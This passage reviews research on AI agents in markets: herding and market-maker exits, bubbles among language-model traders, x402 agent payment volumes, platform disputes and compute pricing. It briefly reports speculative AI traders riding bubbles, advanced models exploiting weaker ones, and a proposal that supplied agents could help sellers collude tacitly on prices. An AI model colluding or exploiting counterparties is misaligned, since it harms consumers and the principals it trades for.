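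Trading against the herd always loses money in this model, because more buying follows a rise and nothing ties the pool's price to an outside market. Following the herd is profitable if the expected price movement exceeds the fee. Each agent that joins makes the price more likely to keep moving in the same direction, so following becomes more profitable as more agents do it. In one example with a fee of 0.20, a follower's average gain before the fee rises from 0.185 when no other agents follow to 0.216 when all do. In a group of learning agents where 15% followed the herd at the start, nearly all stopped, but in a group that started at 40%, the share rose to 98%. The average run of falling prices then lasted 3.6 periods instead of 2.6.

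Aldridge then adds market makers that earn a spread for absorbing the herd's orders. The market makers shorten these runs but lose money on each position when the price keeps moving. The table applies Aldridge's formulas to an example with a spread of 0.20 and a fee of 0.12 for riders. Profits are per unit traded, and riders' capital is relative to a herd of 0.3.

| Riders' capital | Market makers | Riders' profit | Market makers' profit | Average run of falling prices |
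|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, rising | Present | 0.065 | 0.015 | 2.6 periods |
| 0.50, rising | Present | 0.080 | about 0 | 3.0 periods |
| 0.52, rising | Gone | 0.091 | none (would lose 0.011) | 3.4 periods |
| 0.30, falling | Gone | 0.084 | none (would lose 0.004) | 3.1 periods |

When riders' capital reaches about 0.51, the spread no longer covers the market makers' losses, and they all leave together. Each departure makes price runs longer and staying less profitable for the others. For the same reason, none of them wants to be the first to return. They come back only when riders' capital falls below 0.21, so the markets in the first and last rows are very different even though the riders are the same.

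In calm periods, market makers and riders both earn money from the herd. In periods of stress, the market makers no longer earn money but avoid further losses, and the remaining riders earn more than before. Herd-followers, and anyone else who has to sell at that moment, face longer price falls with no one to absorb their orders. Depositors in the pool may also suffer, since its program keeps trading until they withdraw their money. Liquidity also dried up suddenly in the 2010 Flash Crash.

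Paying market makers slightly more could have a large effect. By the same formulas, raising the spread from 0.20 to 0.21 lifts the exit threshold from 0.51 to about 0.77. A platform could fund the payment with a fee on traders who take liquidity, which would also discourage riders. A uniform fee can also drive riders out, but it can't make anyone trade against the herd.

Aldridge checked the theory by simulation, which shows what could happen under its assumptions. The companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026), trained three types of agent on two years of hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. Herd-following agents had the most frequent but shortest periods of heavy loss, while agents rewarded for rapid trading had fewer and longer ones. But each agent trained alone and could not affect prices, and there were no learning market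 makers, so the study could not test joint withdrawal. The findings come from a single training run per configuration, and some of the agents meant to be rational learned to hold nothing. In the price data, one hour's return did not reliably predict the next, so the data showed no clear sign of the herd effect at that timescale.

### Bubbles among language-model traders

Language models can follow a trend without any reward for doing so. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (April 2026) put 20 copies of one model, or 12 copies each of two models, into a simulated stock market for 20 periods. The study used 14 models. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period, 0.7 on average, while cash earned 5% interest. Agents could redeem their shares at a fixed value at the end. The fair price was 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout.

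Bubbles formed in some markets. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. They also tended to sell shares that had gained value and keep those that had lost it. During bubbles, they wrote that they were buying because prices were rising and trying to profit while the bubble lasted. Instructions that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

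A bubble in this market creates no surplus for traders who care only about money, because dividends and the redemption value do not depend on the price. An agent that buys a share at 20 with five periods left and keeps it will end with about 7.7 units less, on average, than if it had kept the cash, and the seller will end with 7.7 more than if it had kept the share. The gains go to whoever sells before the price falls. If an operator's agents all use the same model and instructions, they may all try to sell at the same time.

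Other experiments give mixed results on how common such bubbles are. Galanis summarises one from 2025 in which language models kept prices close to fair value, unlike human traders. In another, from 2026, outcomes ranged from fair prices to speculative bubbles, and advanced models learned to exploit weaker ones. Ouyang and Sui could change the size of a bubble by changing only the instructions, so differences in prompts may explain some of the variation.

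### Real money and luck

Simulated profits may not carry over to real markets, which have fees and more experienced opponents. Galanis cites Sheng and colleagues (2026), who found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than others after adjusting for risk. These funds traded real money, but professionals ran them with AI tools, and funds that adopt such tools early may differ in other ways.

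A live contest in which each model trades its own account would test the agents more directly, but luck could easily decide a short one. AAVE, one of the cryptocurrencies in Aldridge and colleagues' data, had an annual volatility of almost 100%, so holding it for a month would typically produce a gain or loss of about 29%. If six agents had no skill and their monthly results varied independently by that much, the winner would be up about 36% on average before fees. In practice, models trading the same few coins would often win or lose together, so a ranking might show little more than which models had bet on the market rising.

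A small edge takes a long time to detect. If an agent beats the market by an average of 3% a year and its results vary by 10% a year, it would take about 44 years for the gain to reach twice its standard error. Researchers can detect an edge much sooner if the agent makes many independent trades a day, and they can also combine the records of many funds.

Operators can also profit from luck. An operator that entered 100 unskilled agents in the same month-long contest could expect the best to gain about 70%. It could then advertise that agent's record and charge customers to use the agent.

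## Platforms, payments, compute and data: predictions and records

When people and companies send agents into real markets, other companies run the shops, process the payments and rent out the computing power. Economists have made competing predictions about how much of the gains those companies will keep. Payment records, a court case and pricing studies allow some early tests of these predictions.

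### What researchers expect

Rothschild and colleagues expect platforms to lose power if agents can contact one another directly, and to gain it if agents are confined to closed networks. The outcome depends on company policy as well as technology, because a company may forbid its agent to contact outsiders even when the agent could discuss any deal with them in ordinary language. Even in an open network, a platform such as Expedia could still charge for vetting sellers, settling disputes or insuring a trip. In a closed network, the owner could sell the top places in its agents' rankings, as platforms now sell advertising.

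Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to remove some existing rents. Phone companies, for example, profit when customers choose contracts that don't suit how they use their phones. If an agent moves a customer from a $50 monthly contract to a $30 one that would serve equally well, the customer gains $20 a month and the company loses it. But agents can also cause congestion. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers may also respond to better shoppers by making their prices harder to compare. Price differences between shops persisted after the arrival of the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them.

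Hadfield and Koh argue that when agents misjudge what their principals want, independent mistakes largely cancel out in a big market, but a bias that many agents share does not. If a popular model favoured one marketplace, prices would stop reflecting what people wanted. Hadfield and Koh also suggest that a supplier could sell agents that are good at keeping prices high when they deal with one another, which would let competing sellers collude without communicating.

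Tomašev and colleagues worry most about how often agents trade. If a better agent saves its principal 10 cents per purchase, it saves about $10 a year at two purchases a week and $3,650 a year at 100 purchases a day. They propose auctions in which every user starts with the same budget, so that wealth doesn't decide whose agent wins.

Much of this depends on who controls the agent. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for agents that serve users rather than platforms. When a shopper uses an outside agent, the platform loses the chance to steer the shopper, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that it also avoids the expense of running an agent.

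Several of these researchers work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Rothschild and colleagues are at Microsoft, most of Tomašev's group is at Google DeepMind, and one of Shahidi's co-authors works for Amazon.

### How an x402 payment works

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a report from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, describes four emerging payment standards for agents. Google's AP2 verifies that a user has authorised an agent's purchase. OpenAI and Stripe's ACP lets people buy from shops inside a conversation with an assistant. Stripe and Tempo's MPP handles payments between machines, and x402 builds payment into an ordinary web request. Only x402's full volume is visible on public blockchains, so most of the evidence here comes from it, although agents may spend more through the others.

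Suppose an agent wants a company filing that costs 1 cent.

1. The agent requests the filing from the seller's website.
2. The website answers with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states its price and terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent, usually in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, and repeats the request.
4. A payment processor, which the standard calls a facilitator, checks the authorisation and sends the transfer to the blockchain, paying the network's fee itself.
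5. The website delivers the filing after the payment goes through.

The seller would lose money on this sale if the buyer paid by card. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so a 1-cent sale would cost the seller 30 cents in fees. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of the network fee for an x402 payment on the low-fee network Base, about a tenth and a quarter of a cent. If the filing is worth 5 cents to the buyer and costs the seller almost nothing to send, x402 makes possible a gain of nearly 5 cents that card fees would rule out. For the $80 dataset from the first section, a card fee of $2.62 would hardly matter.

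The main weakness is in the last step, where buyers pay before they receive anything and processors forward the money without checking that the seller has delivered (*A402*, 2026). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an alternative in which a shared escrow program holds the payment and later releases it to the seller.

Buyers' agents also make mistakes that the payment system can't catch. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), which gave agents wallets and had them buy data, some sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent already had. The agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. At that rate, a dishonest seller who tried this on every buyer could raise its revenue by 48% without delivering anything more. The agent's final report could still be correct, so its principal might not notice. A simple program that checked each new charge against past receipts would prevent most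 of these losses.

### Announced and measured payments

According to the payments company Eco, Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company that created x402, was reporting 69,000 active agents, 165 million payments and about $50 million in total volume by late April 2026. Readers can easily mistake figures like these for sales. Dune, a blockchain data provider, classifies payments made through agent standards as commerce between businesses and rates its confidence in that classification as "high".

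Hodge counted a similar total on three blockchains, about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025, or 26 cents each on average. The total falls to $25.62 million without addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Most of that money still came from ordinary software. A script that buys the same report every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decides to buy it.

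Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required that this pattern last for months, and that the payer either appear in a public register of agents or buy from more than one seller. By these tests, agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $154,000 to $1.9 million. The true figure could be higher than $1.9 million, because an agent that repeatedly bought one fixed-price service would fail both tests.

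TRM sells blockchain analysis, so it would benefit if agent commerce needed more monitoring, as Hodge concludes. But Ling and colleagues, who are university researchers, also found little identifiable commerce in the headline totals. They examined 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, traced where each payer's money came from and where each recipient sent it, and grouped addresses that seemed to belong together.

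| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: the payer paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: between addresses in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: to someone outside any known group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times over about two weeks in November 2025. Internal payments are harder to judge, because a company that holds wallets for many customers might look like a linked group. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine commerce. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the total they couldn't prove fictitious. The lower limit is $187,861, the amount that demonstrably went from unlinked payers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue.

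| What the figure covers | Period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase's announced total, as Eco reports it | to April 2026 | about $50 million |
| All x402 payments on three blockchains (Hodge) | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million |
| Payments that look like commerce (Hodge) | same | $25.6 million |
| Payments that look like an agent's (Hodge) | same | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |
| All x402 payments on Base (Ling and colleagues) | September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million |
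| Possible range of genuine commerce (Ling and colleagues) | same | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |

An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. It followed one x402 payment program on Base until September 1, 2026, and counted 432,913 payments worth $130,171. Most of that money moved on a single day, in transfers that sent it back to where it started.

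lnpay, one of the largest operators on Base, produced a large payment count at a cost of only about $6,900. It did this by rapidly reusing capital, without any trading advantage. A funding address put in $10,000 and supplied 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a central address, which received $415,765 in total and sent 98% of it back to the funder. If no other money came in, the original $10,000 circulated about 42 times.

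Ling and colleagues note that public rankings order services by number of payments and that some crypto tokens are marketed on the same figure, but they make no claim about any operator's intentions. Processors covered the network fees, so extra payments cost almost nothing. On January 1, 2026, the largest processor began charging for each payment, and the daily count fell by about 684,000. Some of the groups shut down around the same time, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

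The records contain little sign of agents trading with one another. In a market like the one in *Diagon*, an agent would spend some of what it earned on hiring other agents. On Base, money almost always moves from many payers to one central recipient, and the recipients rarely share customers. This pattern shows that the payments are not the many-sided trade economists have predicted. It doesn't prove that they are fake, because an ordinary subscription business would produce the same pattern.

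People probably initiate many of the more genuine purchases. Regular customers of services in the catalogue pay mostly at certain times of day, while payments inside linked groups continue at nearly the same rate around the clock. Software can make payments at any hour, so the daily pattern suggests that it is responding to people.

### Who processes the payments

Ling and colleagues find far more concentration among payers when they count operators instead of addresses. It takes 112 addresses to account for half the payments on Base, but only three operators. Counting addresses also makes the processors look competitive. The 129 addresses they send payments from have a Herfindahl index of 292, but grouping those addresses by company raises the index to about 4,450, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

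| Processor | Payments on Base | Value on Base | Payments on Solana | Value on Solana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 63.5% | 63.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| PayAI | 17.2% | 9.9% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Daydreams | 8.6% | 6.3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Heurist | 5.8% | 0.1% | none | none |
| Virtuals Protocol | 1.5% | 9.8% | none | none |
| Dexter | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 67.7% | 64.7% |

The leading companies hold large shares of a tiny market. If Coinbase had charged a tenth of a cent for each of its 86.9 million payments on Base, it would have collected about $87,000 in nine months. The network fees on those payments would have been between $91,000 and $226,000 by Ling and colleagues' estimates, and some of that money would have come back to Coinbase because it also runs Base. Processing these payments can't have produced much rent so far, and the companies are presumably investing in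 a market they expect to grow.

Sellers can change processors, which limits what a leader could charge later. Coinbase led in x402 payments until mid-December 2025, but around the start of 2026 Dexter handled about half of daily payments and Coinbase a quarter to a third, according to Live Bitcoin News. This shift is weak evidence about real customers, because operators who pay themselves will choose whichever processor is cheapest.

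No single company controls the standard. Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe set up a nonprofit foundation to govern it, with Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and American Express among 20 other members (Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026)). An open standard lets new processors enter but doesn't guarantee that business will spread among them. Hodge found that most identifiable purchases on Base in the first half of 2026 went through a single payment program. When AI services recovered in the middle of the year, a routing service collected most of the payments on their behalf, even though the standard lets agents pay sellers directly.

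The issuer of USDC may benefit more than the processors, since 99.6% of the value moved through x402 was in that token. An issuer usually earns interest on the dollars that back its tokens. That income depends on how much money agents hold, not on how often they spend it. When $10,000 went round lnpay's wallets 42 times, the issuer would have earned interest on only $10,000.

### Who gets paid for data

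Websites have rarely charged for individual requests, because one more visitor costs almost nothing to serve. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to change this by sending far more traffic. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl lets site owners recover the cost of that traffic by charging for each visit. BanklessTimes' *Coinbase and AWS Integrate x402 to Let AI Agents Pay With Crypto* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has added x402 payments to CloudFront, which delivers web pages, and to the firewall that filters visitors.

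Suppose a page costs 0.05 cents to serve and normally earns the site 0.5 cents from advertising. An agent doesn't look at ads, so a free visit costs the site 0.05 cents and may also replace a visit from a person. A charge of 0.55 cents would compensate the site for both. If the page is worth 2 cents to the agent's principal, the visit still leaves 1.45 cents of surplus. A site with unique information could charge nearly 2 cents, while one whose facts are available elsewhere would have to charge much less.

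Cloudflare and Amazon could also gain from such payments, because they already handle traffic between many websites and their visitors and can block agents that refuse to pay. This gives site owners who want to charge agents a reason to stay with these companies. Under x402, the full price goes to the address the seller names, and the processor has to charge separately for its service.

So far, most sellers have earned almost nothing. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found 25,163 resources payable on Base listed in Coinbase's catalogue, mainly data and software services.

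| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Resources in the catalogue | 25,163 |
| Separate addresses that would receive the money | 811 |
| Addresses that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Addresses that had received at least $10 | 249 |
| Addresses that had received at least $100 | 97 |

The median total for the 624 paid addresses was $3.96. Only 474 of the 910 websites behind the listings still answered with a valid request for payment.

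Two sites used templates to produce 77% of the listings and earned about $2,234 between them, or 11 cents a listing. This is the kind of congestion Shahidi and colleagues predicted. A search service could charge for filtering out such listings, so the ease of producing them may create new work for intermediaries even as direct payment removes some of their old work.

These records also contain no high-frequency negotiation. Nearly all sellers charge a fixed price. Only 259 resources offered a variable price, and 185 of those belonged to one address that had never received a payment. The 11 addresses offering variable prices earned at most $1,041 in total. Agents have little reason to haggle over a cent, so Tomašev and colleagues may still be right about the future.

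### Access to shops

Fixed prices and public records are less common in ordinary shops, where the platform often decides what the customer sees. The commentary *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, with François Candelon and Paul-Louis Andres, 2026) describes the leading legal dispute. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued, arguing that the agent had entered its store without permission while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser, and a federal judge blocked the agent. On August 4, 2026, an appeals court overturned that order because the agent acts only on its user's instructions, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". In September, the court refused to rehear the matter, but the underlying case continues.

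Comet makes purchases that a person has requested, so this is not trade between agents, but the ruling could still affect how the gains from agents are divided. Suppose an outside agent saves a shopper $3 on an order and costs the store $2 in lost advertising income. If the store may block the agent, it can demand a fee of between $2 and $3 to let it in. If it may not, the shopper and the agent's operator keep the whole $3, and the store bears the $2 loss. With a right to block, the agent still makes the purchase if the two companies agree on a fee. If they don't, the store can block the agent, and the net gain of $1 is lost.

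Perplexity has accused Amazon of wanting to show people advertisements, and Amazon replies that a store may decide which software can use its site. Neither position guarantees the shopper a good deal. Customers on Amazon's website can see which listings are sponsored and scroll past them, but when an agent returns a short list, they can't tell what it left out or whether a seller paid to be included. Preventing a store from steering its customers doesn't help them much if the agent's operator steers them instead.

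Prices can also be hard to compare. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to shop for the same groceries on Instacart, an American delivery service. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the customer. Instacart said its price tests were limited and random and used no personal data. It ended them within two weeks.

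Manchon and the two co-authors describe the 80-cent gap as value that moved from shoppers to the seller. That is true only if everyone would otherwise have paid $3.99. If the usual price was about $4.40, the test made some customers worse off and others better off, with little change on average. But sellers run such tests to learn what people will pay, and they could use the results to raise prices later. An agent that compared prices across many customers' accounts could reveal the price differences, which gives a shop another reason to keep outside agents away.

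A study of Uber measures a platform's share more directly. Researchers at the University of Oxford, working with the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange, analysed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. After Uber introduced a new pricing algorithm in 2023, its share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Passengers paid more per trip, while drivers' hourly earnings, before costs and adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19. Uber said it did not recognise the figures, and 258 drivers may not represent the whole country. The algorithm is not a bargaining agent, but it has the advantage that a platform's agent would have, because it sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay, and neither side can see the other's amount.

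The closest real case to Hadfield and Koh's warning about agent suppliers is that of RealPage, which sold software that landlords used to set rents. The US Justice Department sued RealPage along with landlords, treating the company as part of the coordination. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from feeding its models current, nonpublic data from competing landlords. The same risk could arise if many shops rented their selling agents from one supplier that learned from all their negotiations.

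### Compute and equal budgets

Agents need processor time to bargain, much of it on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. In a spot market, a buyer pays the current price for time it can use immediately. A futures contract fixes a price for a later date. Suppose an operator needs 1,000 GPU-hours in March and agrees to a futures price of $2.20 an hour. If the spot price in March is $3, the operator pays $3,000 for the time and receives $800 from the contract. If the spot price is $1.50, it pays $1,500 and owes $700. The total cost is $2,200 in both cases. A data centre on the other side of the contract also knows its income in advance, so both can benefit even though the contract itself only moves money from one to the other.

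Market making is harder in processor time than in shares, because a dealer can't store unsold time until a customer arrives. A dealer that owns no processors has to match every contract it sells with one it buys, or accept the risk of a price change. Data centre owners can deliver the time themselves, so they can sell contracts with less risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud services and set many of the prices directly.

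Large owners may also be able to raise the spot price by withholding capacity. Suppose a market has 1,000 GPU-hours available at $2 an hour, and each 100 hours withheld adds 60 cents to the price. An owner of 600 hours who withholds 100 of them sells the other 500 at $2.60 and earns $1,300 instead of $1,200. But an owner of 100 hours who withholds half of them sells the rest at $2.30, and its income falls from $200 to $115. Fast or skilful buying agents can't undo the price increase, since they would mostly compete with one another for the remaining hours.

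Cheaper computing could weaken such owners. In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of the MIT Media Lab compares today's AI to the mainframe era and expects falling costs to let individuals and small organisations run their own agents. Raskar leads Project NANDA, which aims to prevent large companies from closing off networks of agents. But lower costs may not reduce total demand for computing if principals on both sides respond by buying more of it to bargain with.

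Tomašev and colleagues take their idea of equal budgets from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user gets the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid for shared resources such as processor time, datasets or a place at the front of the queue. The result is fair by Dworkin's standard if no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Suppose two users have 100 credits each, and the platform has ten hours of processor time and ten priority places to allocate. One user has long calculations that can wait, and the other has short, urgent ones. If the first spends all their credits on processor time and the second spends all theirs on priority, each gets all of what they want most, and neither would prefer the other's share. Dividing both resources equally would give each user five units of something they hardly need.

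Equal budgets don't produce equal gains. If two users each buy five hours and their agents earn $20 and $10 an hour, the users end up with $100 and $50. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may also bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. Regularly topping up the credits would work like the redistribution in the yard-sale model, at least within this market.

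The budgets also stay equal only if users can't buy credits or register more than once. If one of two users with 100 credits each bought 900 more, that user would have 1,000 of the 1,100 credits in the market and could get 91% of a resource that both wanted. Registering ten agents as ten separate people would have the same effect, so equal budgets depend on knowing who owns each agent. Hodge found that most owners of agents on public blockchains don't declare themselves.
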